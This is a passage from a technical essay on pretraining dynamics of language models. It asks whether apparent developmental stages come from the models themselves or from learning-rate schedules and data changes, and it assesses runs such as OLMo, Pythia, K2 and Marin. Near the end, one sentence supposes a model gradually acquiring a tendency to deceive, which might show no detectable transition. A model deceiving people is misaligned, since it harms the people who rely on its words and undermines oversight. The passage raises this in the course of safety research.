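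A large run can't show whether the decay or something else at the end was responsible, so the team also trained a 160-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with WSD, starting extra decays at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens. If the amount of data mattered most, the later branches should have been much more sensitive to quantisation. All of them finished with a similar quantisation error, although the longest had trained on about eight times as much text as the shortest. The error rose slightly while the learning rate was constant, so training length may also have a small effect.

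The team also repeated the comparison by Kumar and colleagues and likewise found that quantisation error grew with the number of tokens in cosine runs of different lengths. With WSD, the error grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter model. A longer cosine run also spends more steps at a low learning rate, which may be why the amount of data seemed to be the cause.

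Curvature probably connects decay to the damage. If rounding shifts every weight by an independent random amount with variance $\delta^2$, the expected rise in loss near a minimum is

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of all curvatures. In the 160-million-parameter model, this sum was stable at a constant learning rate and rose abruptly during each decay, much like the quantisation error. (The formula is only a guide, because the quantisation method the team used chooses its rounding to limit the damage.)

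Learning-rate decay changes the model here, since the same rounding does more harm afterwards. But greater fragility isn't evidence that the model has learned anything. At full precision, averaged checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase had a higher loss than the decayed branches, but after 3-bit quantisation they had a lower loss than every branch. Although averaging and decay both remove noise, they leave the model in regions of the loss surface with different curvature.

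### Hidden states and sorted data

Researchers can combine many statistics, rather than choose one curve, and let an algorithm find the stages. A hidden Markov model assumes that a run is in one of a few hidden states at each checkpoint. Each state has its own typical values of the statistics, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The fitting procedure searches for the typical values and transition probabilities that make the measured series most likely, then assigns a state to every checkpoint.

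Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, used this method to test whether the order of the training data changes the stages. They retrained models from Pythia, a public family made for studying training, on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed text collection. Every run used the same set of 2,048-token samples. One order was random, and the other three sorted the samples from low to high by one of these scores:

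- the average age at which people learn the words in the sample
- the average frequency of the words
- verb variety, the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the number of all verbs.

The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the random and verb orders only.

At each checkpoint, Elgaar and Amiri computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average norms, means and variances and the singular values of the weight matrices. They fitted a single hidden Markov model to the 14-million-parameter runs in all four orders, with three seeds per order. They tried 1 to 20 states, and five scored best on two standard criteria for choosing the number.

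In these small models, the order of the training data changed how long runs spent in each state, but all four orders produced the same sequence of states. Runs on data sorted by frequency stayed longer in the state labelled P2, and runs on data sorted by age or verb variety stayed longer in P3.

Models can pass through the same five states in the same order and still learn different things. In one test, a model has to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair containing phrases such as "at least" or "at most", and guessing would score 50%. At the end of training, the 14-million-parameter model scored 61.9% with the random order and 35.5% with the frequency order. Averaged over the sizes up to 410 million parameters, the gap was about 14 percentage points.

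With the random order, the singular values of the output matrix became concentrated in a few directions late in training in models of up to 160 million parameters, and the loss got worse. This did not happen in the sorted runs. The random order also produced noisier gradients, measured by their variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient, in models of up to 70 million parameters. By 410 million parameters, the differences between the two orders were small.

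The cause of these differences is less certain, because sorting also changed the mixture of sources over time. The frequency order put more code and programming questions early, medical abstracts in the middle and general web text late. A 31-million-parameter run with the verb order reversed lost much of the accuracy advantage, so the direction matters. But reversing the samples also reverses the order of the sources. Sorting within each source would separate the effect of the sort order from that of the changing mixture.

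The experiment can't rule out the learning-rate schedule as the cause of the shared states, because every run copied the original Pythia schedule. This is a serious concern because the chosen statistics depend on the size of the weights, which the learning rate affects. Under Defazio's approximation for AdamW, the largest weights in a layer settle near $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, so lowering the learning rate to a tenth would eventually shrink them to about 32% of their size. A hidden Markov model with fixed typical values for each state will divide even a smooth drift like this into successive states. The best fit having five states therefore doesn't show that the language model went through five distinct stages.

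The schedule can't be the whole explanation either, since the time spent in each state changed with the data even though the schedule stayed the same. A useful next experiment would be to train the 14-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and assign its checkpoints to the states already fitted, using the original scaling of the statistics. By Elgaar and Amiri's figures, this would take about 320 GPU-hours. If the run never reached the later states, those states would probably reflect the learning-rate decay.

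### The spectrum of representations

A model's activations are further removed from the learning rate than its weights are. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, fed many texts to each checkpoint and recorded the activations of the last layer at the final token. They then measured how the variance of these activations is spread over different directions. If direction $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the variance, the effective number of directions is

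$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

A hundred directions with equal variance give a RankMe of 100.

In OLMo 2 and Pythia models, the measure went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily. It first collapsed, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text that ignored the context. It then grew two- to threefold and later shrank. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the measure showed signs of growing and shrinking again late in training.

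The collapse coincides with learning-rate warmup, so either the warmup or something intrinsic to training could cause it. Li and colleagues showed in simplified models that such phases can arise when some tokens are much more common than others and the model has far fewer dimensions than tokens. That makes an intrinsic cause plausible, but only a run with a different warmup would show whether the timing of the collapse depends on the learning rate.

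The change from expansion to contraction has more support, because the models' predictions changed too. In the Pythia models, predictions matched the statistics of short word sequences in the training text most closely late in the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mainly during the contraction. However, *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) notes that all Pythia sizes used the same data order, batch size, number of steps and type of schedule. Agreement between the sizes therefore can't rule out a cause in the training setup.

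RankMe can also change a great deal without much effect on ability. If one of the hundred equal directions grows until it holds half the variance, RankMe falls from 100 to about 20, although the other 99 still carry the same information relative to one another. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Li and colleagues found that removing the ten most dominant directions lowered accuracy on science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%.

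Earlier training data also affect the measure. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), a model that trained on formal logical derivations before language had a much lower RankMe than the comparison models in the middle and later parts of language training. So a difference in RankMe doesn't necessarily mean that two models are at different stages.

### Predictions that follow longer word sequences

The largest study of behavioural stages looks only at the probabilities that models give to words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and compared the models with n-gram statistics, which predict a word from how often it followed the previous $n-1$ words in the training text. With $n=1$, the prediction depends only on the word's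 frequency.

Each model's log-probabilities for almost 78,000 words, in sentences the models had not trained on, were correlated with those from n-grams of length 1 to 5. The correlation with word frequency peaked first, followed by those with progressively longer n-grams. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell further in the larger models.

A second analysis predicted the log-probabilities from word frequency, the 5-gram statistics and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. It gave three phases:

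1. The weight on word frequency rises to a peak.
2. That weight falls while the weight on 5-grams rises.
3. Both weights change more slowly and begin to level off.

At the peak of the first phase, these three simple predictors explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model, and they still explained at least half of it later in training.

The pattern also held outside transformers. Parc is a set of models with three architectures, six random seeds for each, and the same order of training text across architectures. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher.

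Whether this agreement says anything about the learning rate depends on how much the schedules differed:

| Models | Steps | Tokens per step | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 143,000 | 2 million | Warmup, then cosine to 10% of the peak |
| Open-GPT2 | 400,000 | 0.5 million | Apparently warmup, then gradual decay |
| Parc | 4,000 | 0.5 million | 100 steps of warmup, then cosine |

The Parc settings come from the transformer version's model page on Hugging Face, where the *parc-mamba-seed5* page lists the same settings for a second architecture. Stanford CRFM (2021), the research centre that trained the Open-GPT2 models, says only that it used the schedule common in transformer code at the time.

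The learning-rate schedules differ more in length than in shape. By step 2,560, the Parc learning rate had fallen to about 30% of its peak (if the cosine ends at zero), while the rate in a run of 143,000 or 400,000 steps had barely begun to decay. Since the phases came in the same order, that order probably doesn't depend on reaching a particular point in the decay. But all the models seem to have had a warmup followed by a gradual decay, so the comparison can't show what happens without a warmup or gradual decay.

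Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model at a constant learning rate, and it too learned pairs of tokens before longer sequences. This order is therefore probably intrinsic rather than an effect of the learning-rate schedule.

The timing of the phases is less stable. Models with 0.5 million tokens per step generally entered them after fewer steps than Pythia did, although each step contained less text. A shorter warmup may be one reason. Parc had 100 steps of warmup, while the usual range of 0.1% to 0.5% of training would be 143 to 715 steps in a run as long as Pythia's. The timing is also imprecise because Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia at checkpoints whose step counts roughly doubled each time for most of training.

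The levelling off in the third phase is weak evidence in the Parc runs, because a learning rate that approaches zero makes every weight in the analysis level off. It is stronger evidence in the longer runs, because their learning rate was still high at that point.

Public checkpoints allow a rough check of whether a late marker follows the learning rate. *Pythia* (2023) reports that the learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero in the first release and to 10% of the peak in the second. The two schedules are at 50% and 55% of the peak halfway through training, but at 2% and 12% after 90% of training. A marker that follows the learning rate should be similar in the two releases at first and differ near the end. The second release included a few other small changes, so a difference wouldn't prove that the learning rate caused it.

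### Requiring two kinds of marker to agree

A practical rule is to accept a stage boundary only when two markers change at about the same point, one that the schedule affects directly and one that it doesn't. Trainers can date a change precisely from gradient and weight norms, which take little computation to record at every step, but these norms also react to every change in the schedule. Predictions and induction scores show what the model has learned, but they require saved checkpoints and give less precise dates.

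A pair of markers from the top of the table doesn't satisfy the rule, because the gradient norm and weight norm are related by a formula, and sharpness and sensitivity to quantisation both rise during learning-rate decay. Fourteen weight statistics combined in a hidden Markov model count as one marker.

By this standard, the late rise in SmolLM3's quantisation error doesn't count as a stage boundary, because the evidence for it comes from markers that learning-rate decay changes. The formation of induction heads in the model trained at a constant learning rate meets the standard, since the LLC and the attention scores changed together. The matching change in predictions partly supports the boundary between expansion and contraction in the Pythia models, but confirming it requires a run with another schedule.

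The rule has two weaknesses. New data can move both kinds of marker, so a boundary at the start of midtraining still needs a crossed design. Learning a narrow skill may barely change the norms and curvature, so a boundary where only the predictions change remains a candidate until a rerun tests it.

How strongly a marker reacts to the learning rate also varies between runs, so it helps to measure this. Trainers can start two branches from a checkpoint in the constant phase, away from the suspected boundary, and train both on the same text for a few thousand steps, with the learning rate halved in one. In that branch, the target ratio of gradient norm to weight norm rises by 41%, and the stability limit for sharpness doubles. The model's predictions should differ much less between the branches. If they differ as much as they changed at the suspected boundary, they can't serve as the independent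 marker in that run.

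## Judging a frontier-size run that cannot be repeated

The tests so far need extra training, closely spaced checkpoints or both. Companies usually train their largest model once, and outsiders often get only the final weights. Even the unusually open *K2-Horizon* project has gaps. The K2 Team plot only a few benchmarks over their largest model's training, and they have no scores on these from the first 7 trillion tokens. They changed the evaluation protocol between pretraining and midtraining, so a jump in scores there may not mean that the model improved. They also rewound that run to a checkpoint before the latest one 40 times, so most bends in its curves have an imposed event nearby.

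Someone assessing such a run can still learn a lot by starting with the checks that need the least compute, and doing new training runs only if those checks don't settle the question.

### An order of work and its cost

The costs below are for a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, the length of the main phase of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model.

| Step | What it needs | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
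| Match dates | A full list of imposed events | None |
| Measure loss on fixed text | Saved checkpoints | About 0.001% |
| Compare with a predicted curve | Smaller runs with the same recipe | None if they exist, otherwise about 0.3% |
| Average checkpoints | Several checkpoints on each side of the boundary | About 0.001% |
| Train four short branches | A checkpoint with its optimiser state | 8% at 2% each |
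| Train two proxy models a tenth of the size | The original data and schedule | 20% at 10% each |

The figures for fixed text and averaging assume that each of 20 models is run on 10 million tokens. Running a model on text takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so each of these steps takes about as much compute as training on 67 million tokens.

Branches cost far more in large runs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the main phase took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024. That is about 977,000 GPU-hours, or $1.95 million at their price of $2 an hour. A branch 2% as long as the main phase would cost $39,000, and four would cost $156,000 and occupy the larger cluster for a little over three days. This is a lot for an outside researcher but not for the developer. The team ran midtraining twice in parallel, with 100 billion tokens per run, and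 the whole stage took about a day and a half. Four branches as short as those of Kraus and colleagues would add less than 1% to the cost, but they would detect only fast effects.

Date matching is free, but it says little about a run with many events. If the 40 rewinds of the K2 model had fallen at random over its 450,000 steps, a boundary at a random date would have a 59% chance of coming within 10,000 steps after one of them. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 9%. (The rewinds came in clusters, so the true figures are lower.)

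If a bend in the training loss is absent from the loss on fixed text in every domain, it probably comes from the training text, and the inquiry can end early.

The best reference for the predicted curve is a smaller model trained with the same recipe. *About Delphi*, the model card for a family trained by Marin, describes a forecast published in advance that came within 0.2% of a 25-billion-parameter model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. The forecast covers only the end point, so finding when the loss curve bends also requires the smaller models' full curves. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* offers the spread between random seeds as a scale for judging departures from such curves. A large run has only one seed, so the spread has to be measured on small runs.

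Four of the K2 models, with 3.7, 7, 32 and 36 billion parameters, already form a control group. They trained for the same number of steps on the same 22 trillion tokens, but in two different orders. The 3.7B and 36B models trained on identical batches at every step, and the 7B and 32B models did the same with the other order.

| Where a bend appears | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| In both models with one data order | That stretch of text |
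| In all four at the same step | The shared schedule or mixture, or a transition whose date doesn't depend on size |
| In one model only | A fault, restart or instability in that run |

Checkpoint averages and decay branches can then show whether noise explains the bend, and crossed branches can separate new data from decay.

Proxy runs come last because they take a lot of compute and their results may not transfer to the main run. A proxy with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, would use 1% of the main run's compute. But a learning-rate or data change made at 2 trillion tokens would have to move to 200 billion, while a transition that needs a fixed amount of text would still happen at the same token count. Small models may also never learn the ability being studied. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tested OLMo 2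 models on comparing the areas of countries. The smaller ones didn't learn the task reliably, so the study concentrated on the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Comparing a date with arbitrary dates

A bend near an event looks convincing until one checks how often the curve bends that much anyway. Let $r$ be the loss on fixed text after subtracting a predicted curve, and $\bar r(a,b)$ its average between steps $a$ and $b$. The change at step $t$ is

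$$D(t)=\bar r(t+g,\;t+g+w)-\bar r(t-w,\;t),$$

where $w$ is the length of the windows being compared and $g$ is a gap that allows for a delayed effect. The assessor calculates $D$ at the suspected date and at $n$ arbitrary dates with no known event, all from a similar part of the run. If $k$ of the arbitrary dates have a change at least as large, then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

estimates how often an ordinary date would look this unusual.

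The arbitrary dates have to be far enough apart that their windows don't overlap, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. This severely limits anything measured only at checkpoints. If each comparison uses four checkpoints on each side of a gap of two, it takes up ten, so SmolLM3's 118 public pretraining checkpoints have room for only 11 comparisons, and $p$ can't fall below 1/11, or 9%. No jump in a benchmark score, however large, could pass the usual 5% threshold this way. The training loss is recorded at every step, so it allows hundreds of comparisons.

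*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) illustrates this problem with 45 checkpoints of one OLMo 2 run. As the number of retrieval heads (attention heads that fetch information from earlier text) rose, the average size of the heads' query weights fell, with a correlation of −0.75. The researchers drew no conclusion about which change came first, because a permutation test on such a short, autocorrelated series would make chance patterns look significant.

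The gap $g$ should match how quickly the suspected cause takes effect. A change of text affects the training loss at once, a cut in the learning rate takes effect over a few thousand steps, and a skill taught by new data may need hundreds of billions of tokens. If several gaps are tried and the best one is kept, each gap has to count as a separate test. Six markers with three gaps each make 18 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value below 5% by chance in about 60% of runs with no real effect.

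Comparison with arbitrary dates is even less reliable when the assessor chose the date by scanning the curve for its largest bend, because that bend will always be larger than the bends at the other dates. It is fairer to apply the same scan to a sibling run, or to stretches without events, and compare the largest bends. Alternatively, the assessor can test the date with a marker that was not used in the search. Writing down the dates, markers and gaps before looking at the curve avoids most of these difficulties.

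Event dates also support a test of several boundaries together. Marin's 8-billion-parameter run has five major dated changes in its last 10 trillion tokens. If an effect may take 200 billion tokens to appear, the windows after those changes cover 10% of that stretch. Suppose a search that ignored the event list found three boundaries there, and two fell inside the windows. The probability of two or more doing so by chance is

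$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3\approx2.8\%.$$

That would be fair evidence that imposed events cause boundaries in this run, but it wouldn't show which of the two boundaries an event caused. The calculation also fails if the trainers made changes in response to plateaus, because the dates of those changes then depend on the curve.

### Choosing a public run

Several open runs have events that researchers could test with little or no new training. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues planned a cosine schedule over 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to reach 5.93 trillion. From about step 596,000, the learning rate therefore fell 27% more slowly per token than planned. This event is easy to miss because the rate itself didn't jump. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from steps 512,000 and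 1,024,000 but none between them, so a change in that interval would appear only as a difference between two points. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, so researchers could examine the interval more closely.

SmolLM3's last data change may, by accident, have come shortly before its learning-rate decay. *SmolLM3 Checkpoints* lists the last data stage as starting at step 4.2 million of 4.72 million. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* puts the decay in the final 10% of steps, which would start it at step 4.248 million. If both figures are exact, the public checkpoint at step 4.24 million has trained on 94 billion tokens of the new data at the full learning rate. Comparing it with the checkpoint at 4.2 million would measure the early effect of the data without any decay. But if "10%" is a rounded 11%, both changes came at the same step and the comparison can't separate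 their effects. The published configuration files should show when the decay began.

*Apertus* gives the step and token count of every data change for two model sizes, which changed data at different points. If a training curve bends at the data changes in both models, that would suggest the data changes caused the bends. The trainers also used a new random order at each stage, so the text and its order changed together.

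Marin's 8-billion-parameter run is the best of these for a full set of verdicts. It is far below frontier size but presents the same difficulty, because it is a single run of 12.7 trillion tokens that the trainers kept changing during training. They also decayed the learning rate twice over long periods, returning it to its full value in between, and ran several side branches.

### Verdicts on Marin's 8-billion-parameter run

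| Point in the run | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion tokens | Induction heads, if they formed when expected | Undetermined |
| Up to 2.7 trillion | Loss dips during each short decay | Imposed |
| 2.77 trillion | Brief loss spike | Imposed, but by which change is undetermined |
| 3.78 to 4.78 trillion | Training loss falls, then rises again | Mostly imposed |
| 3.78 to 4.78 trillion | Loss on C4 web text rises | Imposed, probably by text formatting |
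| Branches after 4.78 trillion | Mathematics scores rise | Probably schedule-dependent, through the data |
| Branches after 4.78 trillion | Loss creeps up at a very low learning rate | Schedule-dependent |
| 11.1 to 12.4 trillion | Scores improve during the final decay | Undetermined |
| 12.4 trillion | Loss flattens | Imposed |

The formation of induction heads is the transition most likely to be intrinsic. With Marin's initial batch of 1,024 sequences and context of 4,096 tokens, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts it at about step 250, though warmup may have delayed it somewhat. The first permanent checkpoint came at step 20,000, so the record can't show when or how the heads formed.

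For the first 200,000 steps, Marin lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000, and after that for 2,000 steps in every 20,000. The dips in the loss moved to match the new schedule. This is the test of moving an event, with about 20 decays under each schedule.

At 2.77 trillion tokens, when the spike occurred, Marin tripled the batch size, raised the learning rate by a factor of 1.7, moved to different hardware and corrected the settings that encode token positions. The team suspects the position settings but didn't investigate. The higher learning rate could also be the cause, because the team kept Adam's old running averages and *COPUS* found brief spikes after such a change. A spike at that moment is very unlikely to have an intrinsic cause. Running branches of a few hundred steps, each with one change left out, would identify the cause.

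In its first long decay, Marin lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its value over a trillion tokens and made 30% of the mixture high-quality text. It then restored the learning rate over 2,000 steps and switched to a new web collection, Nemotron-CC. The training loss jumped and settled slightly below its level before the decay, so nearly all of the drop had disappeared, as the noise account predicts. The small remaining improvement could come from the trillion tokens of training or from easier text, because the mixture after the decay differed from the one before it.

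The loss on C4 rose sharply during the first decay and fell during the second, so decay alone can't explain the rise. The web text in the two decays came from different collections, and the Marin team suspects that the formatting of the first matched C4 less well. A comparison at the full learning rate, with the same batch size, supports this: the loss on C4 was considerably lower when training on Nemotron-CC than it had been on the original collection. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the second decay also lowered the learning rate further and used a larger batch.

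After the first decay, Marin trained side branches at the low final learning rate and added synthetic mathematics problems. The GSM8K score rose from 50.9% to 61.1% and the MATH score from 18.4% to 21.1%. The learning rate was constant, so decay didn't cause these gains. Marin describes no control trained on the old data, so further training alone might have contributed. The smaller gain on MATH is safer evidence than the gain on GSM8K, because GSM8K questions from the same mathematics collection leaked into the 32-billion-parameter run, and Marin doesn't say whether these branches were also trained on them.

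The best-tested change in the record is a slow rise in training loss. In another branch, Marin lowered the learning rate from $1.7\times10^{-4}$ to $1.7\times10^{-5}$ over about 100 billion tokens, and the training loss fell at first, then slowly rose. Neither resetting the optimiser nor removing weight decay helped, and a second branch that stopped at $3\times10^{-5}$ had the same problem. Marin then tracked the weights and found that the output layer was growing out of control. A small penalty on the final scores stopped this growth. The model itself had changed, but only at a very low learning rate, so the change depended on the schedule. Marin used the penalty in the main run's final decay.

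The final learning-rate decay began at 11.1 trillion tokens, when the batch also grew by a third, the penalty took effect and the data mixture changed. The finished model scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 65.3% after the first decay. All these changes and 8 trillion tokens of training separate the two scores, so no part of the gain can be attributed to a particular cause.

At 12.4 trillion tokens, Marin stopped lowering the learning rate and kept the other settings the same. The loss curve flattened sharply. In the river valley picture, the noise stops falling at that point and only slow progress remains. Someone who saw only the loss curve could have mistaken the flattening for the model reaching its limit.

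Marin also kept a running average of the weights after 2.77 trillion tokens. The gap in loss between the averaged and current models stayed fairly stable, changing only with the learning rate or the data, so a hidden change in the noise is unlikely during the long constant phases. The account mentions no unexplained bend in those phases either, but nobody seems to have searched for one with markers other than losses and benchmark scores.

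### What would have decided the open cases

Determining when the induction heads formed would have required a few dozen checkpoints from the first 2,000 steps. Marin can still make them by rerunning those steps, which takes only 8.4 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the run. If the exact software and data order are still available, the rerun should closely follow the original.

The later cases need checkpoints with the full optimiser state from just before each change. Marin's checkpoints are spaced so far apart that the nearest one could be up to 252 billion tokens too early. Saving more of them is practical if trainers do it only around planned events. Weights and both of Adam's averages in 32-bit precision take 12 bytes per parameter, or about 96 gigabytes for this model. The largest K2 model would need about 4.5 terabytes, so saving full states before and after five events would take 45 terabytes.

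The final decay also needed a control branch with the old data, and benchmark scores from immediately before the decay. An extra branch proved informative in Marin's later 32-billion-parameter run, where both attempts at the final decay started from the same checkpoint and used the same learning rates and batch size. The second attempt scored 42.7% instead of 29.3% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 15.3% instead of 10.4% on MATH. Decay can't explain these differences. The likely cause is the new mixture, which included extra Python code, although the better shuffle may have helped too.

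To judge the run, outsiders need the event list, the loss at every step (including steps on abandoned branches), and losses on a fixed set of texts from each domain. Without optimiser states, they can still average checkpoints and measure abilities, but restarting training from a checkpoint to create a new branch would itself disturb the model at the start.

Comparing public models can partly make up for missing branches. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks the emergence of skills in nine models from four families, using about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens. Two of the models come from the same project but were trained on very different data mixtures, one oriented towards code and the other towards ordinary language. If skills appear in the same order in models whose learning-rate and data changes fall at different points, those changes are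 unlikely to determine the order. The timing of individual skills remains uncertain because data, architecture and schedule all differ between families.

### Do small transitions average out?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that large models have stage boundaries worth looking for. They expect the behaviours that matter most to be spread over much of the network and learned gradually, or through a huge number of small transitions of different sizes that would add up to a smooth, messy curve. On this view, tiny models show stages because a few of their components can form only after others have, and that pattern may not appear in a model that learns thousands of things at once.

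Researchers who study developmental stages reply that transitions probably vary widely in size. The largest change how the whole network computes, as the start of in-context learning does, and should be the easiest to find. Researchers can then improve their methods to find smaller ones. They concede that there may be a gap in size between a few obvious transitions and the ones that matter for safety, which may be too small to detect with reasonable resources.

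As a rough calculation, suppose a run contains 1,000 transitions at random times, each lasting 1% of the run and lowering the loss by 0.0001 nats. On average ten are in progress at any time, give or take about three. The loss falls by about 0.001 nats in each hundredth of the run, and no single transition stands out. A transition that lowered the loss ten times as much would double the fall for that period, putting it about three standard deviations above average. But the extra 0.001 nats would still be well below the typical error of a loss law.

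So even a comparatively large transition can disappear from the total loss. The normalised loss curves of the four K2 models follow nearly the same path after warmup, and the K2 Team does not mention any shared bump. This is consistent with the averaging argument, but also with a series of transitions too small to see. The comparison begins after 60 billion tokens, when induction heads had probably already formed.

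A marker built for one skill avoids the averaging because it measures only that skill. The retrieval heads in OLMo 2 are the best example from a single large run. Their number rose abruptly rather than gradually, which is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. However, the checkpoints were on average 86 billion tokens apart, so the rise could still have taken many thousands of steps. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* notes that the abruptness may depend on that run's optimiser, data and learning-rate schedule.

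A change in data can also directly cause a large jump in ability. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* reports that the GSM8K score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose from 25% to 58% by the checkpoint 5 billion tokens into midtraining. If the learning rate fell linearly over the 50 billion tokens of that phase, it had dropped by only a tenth by then, so the new mathematics data are the likely cause. Scores on HellaSwag barely changed during midtraining. The GSM8K jump is as sharp as any that a theory of developmental stages would predict, but it probably would not have happened at that point without the change in data.

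A single run can therefore show that some changes don't average out, but not that those changes are intrinsic to the model's development rather than effects of the learning-rate schedule or data. A gradual, widely spread behaviour, such as a growing tendency to deceive, may have no transition point to find. In that case, testing the behaviour directly at regular intervals would be safer than waiting to detect a transition before testing.
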